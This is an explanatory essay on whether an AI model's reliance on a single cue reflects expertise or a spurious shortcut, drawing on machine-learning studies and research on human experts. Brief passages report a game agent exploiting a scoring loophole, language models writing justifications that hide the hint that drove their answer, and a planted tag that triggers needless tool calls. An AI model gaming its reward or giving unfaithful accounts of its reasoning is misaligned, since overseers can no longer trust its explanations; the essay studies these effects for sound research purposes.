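# Telling expert shortcuts from spurious ones in AI model reasoning

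## What does it mean for a model to rely on one cue?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into answers. It uses cues, which are features of a case that carry information about the answer, such as the darkness of a mole when the program looks for skin cancer. Researchers have methods for finding which cues an answer depended on, and occasionally they find an answer that depended on a single narrow cue. The overseer, the person or body that decides whether to rely on the model's way of reaching answers, then has to work out whether the model has learned something sound or something that will fail elsewhere.

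The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and they scored almost the same on horses. An older design called a Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45 per cent average precision (a measure of how well a program ranks the true horse pictures ahead of the rest), and a deep neural network reached 81.60 per cent. The researchers then mapped which pixels each program's answers depended on. They found that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on a copyright watermark in the lower left corner.

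About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a watermark. When the researchers erased it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection came from an automatic trawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had watermarks. The competition's organisers and participants did not notice for many years.

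Relying on one cue doesn't by itself mean that a model cheated, since skilled people often decide on one or two cues as well. A hoof would also have been one cue. The watermark is a bad cue because it has nothing to do with horses and other people's horse pictures will lack it. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a model that did well while relying on narrow evidence. It played Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball and paddle knock bricks out of a wall, and as training went on, it drew its evidence from fewer parts of the screen. In the end, much of that evidence came from the corners, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel through the wall, an efficient trick that human players use too.

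A decision based on several cues can still be unsound. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose label "ox" depended partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people, all common in its training pictures of oxen. The researchers generated pictures that had these things but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores with those for real oxen. They measured the difference by AUC, which here is the chance that the network scores a random picture of a real ox above a random picture without one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With one of the misleading cues in the picture, the AUC stayed above 0.98. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of the pictures without an ox.

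### How a model picks up a cue

Suppose a developer wants to sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Training shows the model pictures with their correct labels and adjusts its internal numbers so that its answers match the labels more often. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that nothing in this procedure specifies what makes a bird a waterbird. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model that relies on the background will get most of the pictures right.

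Which cue a model relies on depends partly on cue validity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer among the cases in a stated set where it points to any answer. The watermark predicted horses well inside the collection, but it was no help with the four fifths of horse pictures that lacked one. Reliance also depends on how easily the model can extract the cue, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call availability. They drew pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label. When the circle was four times the size of the square, a standard image network relied on the circle more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even where the circle was less reliable. In a version with plain numbers, networks relied too much on a cue that was right 85 per cent of the time and too little on one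 that was right 90 per cent of the time, because the less reliable cue's signal was 64 times as strong. The ideal classifier also gave some weight to the less reliable cue when the two were correlated, so some use of such a cue is statistically sound.

Text models also rely on single cues. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) gives the example of a film review containing the phrase "7 out of 10", which can be enough for a model to judge the review positive even after someone rewrites the rest to be hostile. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports an experiment on a language-model agent, a model that can call tools such as web search. The experimenters planted an arbitrary tag among the factual questions in its training, and afterwards the tag triggered needless searches on mathematics problems. A matching tag planted among the mathematics problems had almost no such effect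 on factual questions, so planting a cue does not always make a model rely on it.

The usual test can miss a model's reliance on one cue because it uses a random part of the same collection, so the test pictures share any odd regularities in the training pictures. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of its picture and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned the positions. It could have classified the original pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (moons were smaller), and no amount of testing on more such pictures could have shown which rule it used.

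The term "shortcut learning", in its current sense, comes from that paper. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions", including real-world use. They place shortcuts between two other kinds of rule. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. The intended rule, shape in this case, works on both and on different data as well. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) similarly describes a shortcut as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training. Neither definition depends on how many cues the rule uses, so a one-cue rule that keeps working under the conditions the developer cares about is not a shortcut.

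### Four kinds of explanation

Erasing a watermark is easy once somebody suspects it. Until then, an overseer usually has to start from an explanation of the model's output. Four kinds of explanation are in common use.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. The version in the horse study divides the score for "horse" among the pixels. Such a map shows where the evidence was, but not what it was. *xAI-CV* (2025) notes that the same highlighted patch could stand for a bird's beak or just a bright area, and that some methods produce similar maps even after the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The choice of method also matters a good deal. In a worked example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model trained on pictures with a marker in one corner scored 98.0 per cent on marked test pictures and 63.0 per cent on clean ones.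 On marked pictures, two mapping methods both pointed to the corner nearly every time. On clean pictures, one still pointed there 92 per cent of the time and the other 56 per cent. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately planted cues in models and found that maps could confirm a visible cue the user already had in mind. The maps did poorly when the cue was a blurred background, and sometimes pointed to a planted cue in models that did not use it. In a companion study with 200 people, participants who were not warned about the planted cue failed to detect it with any of the explanations offered.

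Counterfactual images are versions of an image altered just enough to change the model's output. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, contrast them with saliency maps, which mark what supports the present answer, whereas a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the model to give another. Counterfactuals avoid the problem with same-source tests because, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) argues, a developer can change the suspect feature directly and needs no unbiased test set. The weak point is the editing. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, chose the edits in advance, adding one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, and found that every diagnostic model they tried also shifted its predictions for diseases they had not added. But for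 most conditions, their editing tool also added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the images, which may explain some of the shift. Kelly and colleagues object that tools of this kind explain one black box with another. Their own method uses no image generator and borrows pixel values that the classifier already treats as evidence of disease, but the result may not look like a real disease.

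Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can name a cue in plain words, which no heatmap does, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what drove the output. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models that, on reading that a famous professor favours option C, choose C whether or not it is correct and then write a justification for it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints it received and fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A chain of thought that omits a cue is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it. According to earlier work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model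 needs it to reach the answer, so chains of thought are more reliable on hard problems.

The remaining kind looks inside the model for units, or combinations of units, that become active for one recognisable thing. Researchers then name these internal features. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron for watermarks in one image network, and neurons for rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin in a network that detects melanoma. They noticed the watermark neuron because it matched none of the concepts on their list, so this approach can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies of a popular tool for extracting such features from language models, and treat a feature's description as a hypothesis that needs testing. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*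 (2026) shows one reason why. Of 722 features that people had labelled, 82.1 per cent shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". A named feature may also be only one of the routes by which a cue affects the answer. When Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 suspect neurons out of 512 in the melanoma network, a reddish tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless moles and other non-melanoma images by more than 20 per cent.

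### Three questions to keep apart

These explanations all help show whether the model uses the cue, but they don't settle whether the cue stays reliable in new conditions or is right for the decision at hand. In the horse case, the answers to all three questions counted against the watermark. For other cues, some answers can be favorable and others unfavorable.

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a cue by changing the cue and leaving everything else alone. The answer may vary from case to case, so finding that one decision relied on a single cue does not show that the whole model relies on one cue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps into groups, they found that the classifier recognised some horses by the watermark, some by the wooden hurdles of a show-jumping course and some by the horse and rider.

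Whether a cue keeps predicting the answer depends on facts about the world. For example, a model might predict pneumonia partly from the fact that the patient was lying down for the X-ray. Severe illness keeps patients in bed and also makes pneumonia more likely. Severity is then a confounder, a third factor that produces both the cue and the answer, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. Such a cue may keep predicting well as long as the confounder works in the same way. Distribution shift, a change between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on, can stop it from working. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that had learned to identify hospitals, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could do reasonably well by using each hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

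Whether a cue is the right one depends on the purpose of the decision. People call a cue spurious when the model should not rely on its link to the answer for the task, but they give different reasons for that "should". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature either. Lapuschkin and colleagues also watched a network play a video version of pinball. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball ran back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This strategy is rational for someone who wants points in that program, but on a real table it would trigger the tilt mechanism after a few shoves. In the bird photographs, the background should remain somewhat predictive, because waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are, but it is still the wrong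 cue if the developer wants the model to go by the bird. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious.

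## Do human experts also decide on one or two cues?

In *How much information does an expert use?* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau rejected the common assumption that experts draw on more cues than novices, which he called the information-use hypothesis. He based this largely on studies that he and his colleagues had run with working professionals. If the hypothesis were right, somebody who decides on one or two cues would probably not be an expert, and an overseer could count the cues in a model's explanation and mark the model down for using only one.

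### Auditors, students and pigs

One of those studies concerned auditors, the accountants who check a company's books. Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad (1987) recruited two groups of professionals, of ten and eleven people, and eleven accounting students. Everybody read 32 invented cases, each with eight kinds of financial information, and judged whether an item in the accounts was material, meaning large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The researchers then worked out which kinds of information influenced each person's judgements.

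The professionals and the students both used about three cues. But the professionals relied mostly on one, the effect on net income, while the students had no dominant cue. The professionals were also more consistent. So on this task the professionals' judgements seemed narrower than the students', which doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Because the cases were invented and had no true answers, though, the study can't show that relying on net income made anyone more accurate. Auditors may rely on it just because they learn the same convention.

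The figure of three is also somewhat doubtful. Researchers usually get such counts by fitting an equation that predicts a person's judgements from the cues, then counting the cues whose weights are statistically significant. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, objects that a cue can fail this test merely because the person judged too few cases. Beckstead's main example is a study by Phelps and Shanteau (1978), in which seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs. The judges seemed to use 10.1 cues on average when each made 128 judgements of pigs described on 11 characteristics, but 0.9 when they made 16 judgements from photographs.

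Phelps and Shanteau thought the difference arose because the characteristics of real pigs tend to be correlated. Beckstead recalculated how strongly each cue was linked to the ratings and found that many of the links were stronger with the photographs, although fewer were significant. The number of cues counted also depends on how strict the test is. In a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided from eight symptoms whether to prescribe haloperidol, the average was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 cues, depending on the threshold.

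With only 32 cases per person, the auditor study could easily have missed cues that people used a little. The finding that one cue dominated is more reliable, because it depends on the relative sizes of the weights and not on the threshold. But this kind of equation only describes which judgements go with which cues. It doesn't show how the person reached them. An auditor who checks net income first and reads on only in doubtful cases might produce much the same equation as one who weighs all eight items every time.

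Some experts combine many pieces of information. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. Both did a substantial amount of what Slovic calls configural processing, in which the meaning of one factor depends on the values of others. Two brokers are a very small sample, but they show that experts don't always rely on only a few cues. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) held that experts' competence depends partly on the kind of task they face.

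### One shape, and the birds that break the rule

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, before they spend money feeding birds that will never lay. Combs and other visible signs appear only after about a month, so a professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent of them right. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

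In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years, and had him circle the parts that mattered on 18 photographs. Inside the circles, they noticed that the male bead bulges outwards and the female one is flat or hollow. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, he agreed that the difference distinguished the sexes.

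Thirty-six students and academics who knew nothing about sexing chicks then took the photograph test. They got 60.5 per cent right, where guessing would have given 50. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and which shape meant which sex, and their accuracy rose to 84 per cent. The others retook the test without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' full-time work scored 72 per cent.

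The test put the professionals at a disadvantage, so it doesn't show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of practice. The photographs came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types, and the professionals made no mistakes on the most common ones. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that if each type had appeared as often as it does in real flocks, the professionals would have scored 84.1 per cent and the instructed novices 89.8. The professionals also couldn't handle the chicks. With a live chick, they can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. One photograph showed a female bead from an angle that made it look convex, and all five professionals called it male.

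The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. Before the instruction, the pictures that novices got wrong correlated only weakly with the ones that professionals got wrong (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. People who fail on the same pictures are probably looking for the same thing, so professionals very likely rely heavily on the shape of the bead when they judge such pictures.

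By their own estimates, the sexers reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months but needed an average of 3.3 years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types in which the usual shape is hard to make out. They kept at it because mistakes were expensive. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 95 per cent of the time would have owed the hatchery 80 cents for every hundred birds, while one who was right 99 per cent of the time would have earned 64 cents.

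Biederman and Shiffrar think the sexers probably handle the rare birds differently, by matching each one to a remembered type and using details that they ignore in ordinary chicks. If so, a sexer decides on one cue most of the time and knows when not to rely on it. The novices had learned the cue without the exceptions, so on most birds they would have been indistinguishable from the experts.

### What experts can say about their own cues

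The sexers could explain their judgments somewhat better than their reputation suggests. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is close to the rule Biederman and Shiffrar wrote down, and they knew they were looking at the bead. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and none remembered being shown a simple diagram.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) of nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. When the researchers asked about particular incidents instead of a general account, the nurses described a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite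 of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who knew only adult medicine might have found them reassuring. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues went into a training programme.

Unlike the chick sexers, the nurses drew on several cues for their quick, wordless judgements, so speed and a lack of explanation are poor signs that somebody is using only one. But the method is limited because when people go back over an incident, they report what they remember noticing, and some of that may not have influenced them at the time.

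Other research gives a mixed picture of how well people know which cues they use. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that experts' reports of their general strategies are often incomplete or even inaccurate, so people who build computer models of expert judgement have had to use several techniques to capture it. In one standard test, people divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and researchers compare these points with the weights in the fitted equation. The two tend to agree poorly, and people usually claim to use more cues than appear in the equation. But when Reilly and Doherty (1989) showed students the fitted weights of several people, seven of eleven recognised their own. In a larger study by the same researchers, 35 of 77 did. They suggested that people may have reasonable insight but no good way of expressing it.

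Beckstead doubts how much these results show. The researchers printed a zero wherever a cue failed the significance test, and most of the students said they used the pattern of zeros to identify themselves. In other studies, the same kind of test may make people's reports look less accurate than they are, since someone who truthfully reports using a minor cue will seem wrong if the study had too few cases to detect it. An overseer who hopes to check a model against an expert's own list of cues should expect that list to be unreliable, but the size of the error is uncertain.

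### Burglars, police and customs officers

Some experts can name the cue they rely on. *Simply criminal* (2011) studied how burglars judge whether anyone is at home. It found that they did better than chance and relied most on the presence of a vehicle, which was also the most valid cue available. Most of them correctly named their own main cue.

Psychologists often compare choices like these with a rule called take-the-best. A person following it checks the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that favours one option over the other. In a hard case they may check three or four cues, but only the last one checked determines the choice, whatever the remaining cues favour. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which several weak cues can together outweigh a strong one.

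Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2009) asked experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students which home in each pair was more likely to be burgled, based on eight cues. Take-the-best fit the burglars' and police officers' choices best, while a weighted sum fit the students' best. Yet the police officers' opinions about which cues mattered were closer to the students' than to the burglars'. If burglars know best what attracts a burglar, the officers used the same kind of rule as experts but chose their cues more like novices.

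Pachur and Marinello (2013) found a similar split between airport customs officers and a control group of novices. Both groups decided which passengers to search, based on descriptions that each contained several cues. According to Decision Science News, the researchers compared the decisions with four strategies: a weighted sum, a sum that counts every cue equally, take-the-best, and guessing. Take-the-best fitted most of the officers, whereas strategies that combine the cues fitted most of the novices. The officers also saw bigger differences in validity between the cues, which partly explained why their strategies differed. This makes sense because someone who thinks one cue is far better than the rest has little reason to consider the others, while a beginner who can't tell which cues are better may as well use them all.

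These results describe how people chose. The passengers and the pairs of homes existed only as descriptions, so a close fit to take-the-best is no evidence that the officers would catch more smugglers than the novices. A close fit means only that take-the-best matched people's choices better than the other candidate rules did.

### Magistrates who followed the prosecution

When a court in England or Wales decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, it must by law consider matters such as the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and ties to the community, and the strength of the evidence. Dhami (2003) compared magistrates' decisions in two London courts with a weighted sum of the available cues and with a much simpler rule called the matching heuristic. This rule starts from a default, here release without conditions, and checks a short list of cues in order.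 The first cue that points towards a harsher decision determines the decision.

The matching heuristic predicted the decisions better. Its cues included whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, and whether the police had already imposed conditions or kept the defendant in custody. In most cases, someone who knew what the prosecutors or police wanted could have predicted the magistrates' decision without knowing much else about the defendant.

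Such a rule has some merit, because prosecutors have read the file, so their request may sum up many relevant facts, and the magistrates had little time. But a court hears the case so that someone other than the police and prosecution decides it, and a court that repeats their request adds very little. The rule predicts the courts' decisions well, but that doesn't show that it identifies the defendants who would abscond or reoffend. A model trained on these courts' past decisions would also learn to rely on the prosecution's request, and it would score well because the request predicts those decisions.

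The evidence that the magistrates relied on one cue is open to dispute. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, repeat Bröder's criticism that this line of work let the matching heuristic use the best number of cues but made the weighted sum use them all. They also thought the weights in the weighted sum were poorly chosen. Their study tried to let both models perform as well as they could on 639 files from two traffic judges in an Israeli city, and found no significant difference between them. The matching heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted sum needed six to nine. Neither model predicted sentences well. In earlier runs, the better versions of the matching heuristic were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Since both models fit loosely and about equally well, we can't tell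 from the fit which is closer to how the judges think.

The files did contain one strong cue. The first judge gave a heavier than average punishment to 89 per cent of Arab defendants who had failed to appear in court. The figure was between 45 and 49 per cent for Arab defendants who did appear and for Jewish defendants whether they appeared or not. The combination of being Arab and failing to appear predicted the judge's severity better than the seriousness of the offence did, and the second judge's files had no similar pattern. The finding rests on a small number of cases, and archives can't show what the judge had in mind. Still, if we only counted cues or measured consistency, an experienced decision-maker who was steadily harsher towards one such group would look rather like the auditors who relied on net income.

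### Knowing which cue, and when

The number of cues is therefore a poor guide to expertise. Larrick and Feiler report that researchers have reached no consensus on whether experts use more cues than novices. Experts who think aloud typically mention more and better cues than novices, but they are also quick and selective. Consistency is a better sign of expertise, but the traffic judge's files suggest that it means little when the cue is wrong. The more dependable signs are choosing a cue that bears on the question and recognising when it fails.

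Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment on skin disease that shows how extra information can get in the way of this. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) showed doctors a photograph of a skin complaint, a written list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Every item on the list was accurate, but only some were relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors still in training did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, presumably because it pointed out features they would have overlooked. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when the photograph followed. The list seems to have disrupted their own way of finding the relevant features.

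Experts may also use different cues in different cases. McCormack, Wiggins and colleagues (2014), in *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care*, fitted eye-trackers to six specialists and twelve trainees as they assessed a lifelike infant manikin with breathing trouble. In one scenario the manikin had a coughing fit, and the bedside nurse was the most useful source of information. In the other it had a seizure, and the face mattered more because it showed whether the child was conscious. The specialists spent relatively more time looking at the head and face during the seizure than during the coughing fit. The trainees spent more time looking at the nurse than the specialists did.

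Six specialists are a small sample, the researchers classed them as experts by job title, and a doctor can look at a face without using what they see there. But if the specialists' gaze did follow their reasoning, part of their skill was switching from one cue to another, and an explanation of a single decision could not show that.

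## When is a single cue good enough?

A customs officer or burglar who makes a decision from one cue assumes that the cue is usually right and that the other cues would seldom change the answer, both of which researchers can measure.

A cue's validity is R / (R + W), where R is the number of cases in which the cue points to the right answer and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with data on 50 American cities. The task is to say which of two cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants, using six yes/no cues. A "yes" always points towards more homelessness. Here are four of the cities, with the most valid cue at the top.

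| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | yes | no | yes | no |
| Few vacant homes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Warm climate | yes | no | yes | yes |
| High unemployment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| High poverty | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Little public housing | yes | yes | no | no |

Four cities make six pairs, and in four of those pairs the two cities differ on rent control. Rent control as a cue gives the right answer for three of these four pairs and the wrong one for Chicago and New York, so its validity among these cities is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Among all 50 cities, its validity is 0.90.

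The discrimination rate is the share of all pairs that a cue separates, which for rent control is four out of six here. A very valid cue can be nearly useless if it separates few pairs. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) used nine cues to judge which of two German cities had more inhabitants. Being the national capital had a validity of 1.00 but separated only 2 per cent of the pairs. Having a football team in the top division had a validity of 0.87 and separated 30 per cent, while having a university had a validity of 0.71 and separated 51 per cent. Anyone who decides by the most valid cue will therefore often need another cue for the pairs it doesn't separate.

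### Take-the-best, step by step

A person using take-the-best goes down the list of cues until one city has a "yes" and the other doesn't, then chooses the city with the "yes". In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's version, a person who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses it without checking any cues, and a person who runs out of cues guesses.

For New York and New Orleans, the rule stops at rent control and correctly chooses New York. Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so the rule goes on to vacant homes and correctly chooses Chicago before reaching climate, which would have favoured New Orleans. For Los Angeles and New York, the first five cues are tied, and the rule correctly chooses Los Angeles because of public housing, the least valid cue on the list. The only pair it gets wrong is Chicago and New York.

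An explanation of the choice between Los Angeles and New York would show that it depended on public housing alone, although the rule had checked five better cues first. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think this may explain why professionals claim to use seven or so criteria when experiments suggest they use only one. Both could be true if professionals have many cues available but only one decides each case.

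### When the other cues can't outvote the first

A single cue is good enough if the remaining cues couldn't have changed the answer. Suppose a rule adds up four yes/no cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the top cue favours option A, then A gets 8 points, and the other three cues can give option B at most 7. The same is true further down the list, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. The weighted sum therefore always agrees with the first cue that separates the options.

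With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the top cue is still the most important, but the other three add up to 9. The cue worth 4 combined with either of the smaller ones outweighs the top cue.

Psychologists call weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 noncompensatory, because the lower cues can't compensate for the top one. Martignon and Hoffrage (2002) proved that take-the-best is exactly as accurate as a weighted sum with such weights if it checks the cues in the same order. The result requires yes/no cues. If the cues are quantities, such as the darkness of a mole, a difference of 0.1 on the cue with a weight of 8 adds only 0.8 points, and a difference of 1 on the next cue outweighs it by adding 4.

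Noncompensatory weights seem to be fairly uncommon. Gigerenzer and colleagues report them in 4 of 20 real datasets. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets, from ecology to sport, and tested them on pairs of objects not used in the fitting. When every cue was converted to yes/no, an average of 17 per cent of the weighted sums had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 datasets almost none did. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue that separated two objects gave the same answer as the full weighted sum for 96 per cent of pairs, or 85 per cent when the cues kept their original numbers.

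One-cue decisions usually agree with the full sum because the other cues seldom all point the other way. In about half of the pairs with yes/no cues, one object was at least as good as the other on every cue, so the exact weights didn't matter. In many more pairs, it was enough to know the order of the weights. Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of coins. One has six dollar coins, four 50-cent coins and two 10-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one. The second pile has more 50-cent coins, but its running count is lower at every stage (3 against 6, then 8 against 10, then 9 against 12). We can therefore tell that it is worth less without knowing exactly how much more a dollar is worth than 50 cents. On average, this kind of comparison settled 87 per cent of the pairs with yes/no cues and 58 per cent of those with numerical cues.

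A model that relies on one cue can give almost the same answers as one that weighs everything, even when the other cues could in principle outvote it. There were bad exceptions, though. In the worst numerical dataset, the one-cue rule was only about half as accurate as the weighted sum and no better than tossing a coin. Şimşek also took the order of the cues from the fitted weighted sum, so the results show that a good one-cue rule usually exists, but somebody working from experience might not find it.

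### Does one cue ever do better?

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) found that take-the-best could beat methods that used all the cues. They tested each method on 20 datasets, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and rainfall, letting it learn from half of the objects and then compare pairs from the other half. The competing methods included multiple regression, which chooses the weights that best fit the learning data, and a method that counted the cues in favour of each option.

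Regression got 77 per cent of the comparisons right on the half of the data it had learned from, compared with 75 per cent for take-the-best and 73 per cent for counting. On the new half, take-the-best got 71 per cent right, counting 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent. On average, take-the-best looked up 2.4 of the 7.7 available cues.

Regression lost its lead because it overfitted. It has to estimate a weight for every cue, and when it has few examples, some of those weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best only needs to get the order of the cues roughly right. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a similar effect within take-the-best. The cue order that worked best on half of the German cities did worse on the other half than an order based on cue validity.

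A lead of three percentage points over regression is modest, and plain regression is not a very strong benchmark. Şimşek used a version that penalises large weights, which was more accurate than plain regression in most datasets. The one-cue rule was about as accurate as this version in the median dataset with yes/no cues, and 96 per cent as accurate with numerical cues.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also identify conditions in which one-cue rules should perform worse. Counting does better when there are many useful cues, because errors from some can be offset by others, while take-the-best does better when there are few cues relative to the number of objects. A photograph contains very many possible cues, so on this point the theory gives little support to an image classifier that uses only one.

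Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, reran the German cities task, this time comparing take-the-best with a small neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that compare each new case with remembered ones. Take-the-best did best when there were few examples to learn from and almost as well as the others when there were many. Since nearly every method scored about the same, they concluded that the task was a poor way to tell which one people use. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) reply that take-the-best nearly always beats more elaborate methods when the learning sample is small, and they see a similar pattern in Chater and colleagues' results.

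The two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the scores. The most useful point for an overseer is that small samples favour one-cue rules. This could help justify a model's use of a single cue if it learned about a rare disease from a few dozen patients, but it is a weak defence if the model learned from a hundred thousand X-rays.

Chater and colleagues also question whether using fewer cues saves time. It does for someone who looks up facts one after another, but a neural network can process all its inputs in parallel. An auditor who stops reading after net income saves effort, but a network that relies on a watermark has already processed the rest of the picture. Saving time therefore doesn't explain why the network relies on one cue. The other cues may add nothing, or the one it uses may have been the easiest to learn.

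Their broader objection is that saying "it works in its environment" doesn't explain why a rule works. A proper explanation, they argue, has to draw on principles such as those of probability theory. Parpart, Jones and Love take this approach in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, treating simple heuristics as statistical inference that starts from very strong assumptions. If that is right, a one-cue rule is only as good as its assumptions about the cases it will be used on.

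It is also unclear how many people use take-the-best. In two experiments by Bröder (2000), only 28 per cent of participants in one and 53 per cent in the other behaved roughly as it predicts, and some similar rules would have predicted the same behaviour.

### The same cue at two hospitals

Czerlinski et al. and Şimşek each drew their test cases from the same datasets as their learning cases. Their results show that one-cue rules work well with small samples, but not how well such rules work outside those datasets.

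In this invented example, a model looks for pneumonia and relies on whether the patient was lying down for the X-ray. At one hospital, only very sick patients lie down, and the cue is right in 90 of 100 cases, so its validity there is 0.90. At another hospital, staff X-ray most patients lying down, and the same cue is right in 55 of 100 cases, hardly better than guessing. A cue's validity therefore depends on the environment, and a validity figure means little without a description of the cases it was measured on.

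Pooling data from the two hospitals can hide the problem. If a developer tests the model on 1,000 cases from the first hospital and 100 from the second, and the cue is right at the same rates as before, it will be right in 955 of the 1,100 cases, or 87 per cent.

The best cue can also change from one place to another. Suppose a shadow on the lung is right in 75 of 100 cases at both hospitals. Take-the-best would then check the patient's position before the shadow at the first hospital, and the shadow before position at the second. Relying on position at both hospitals would give the right answer in 145 of 200 cases, compared with 150 for the shadow. Yet a developer with data only from the first hospital would have good statistical reason to prefer position.

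### Brunswik's lens

In the lens model, devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, a judge can't see the truth directly and views it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. When judgements are inaccurate, the cues may predict the truth poorly, or the judge may use them inconsistently or give them the wrong weights. Later researchers turned the model into an equation that separates these problems.

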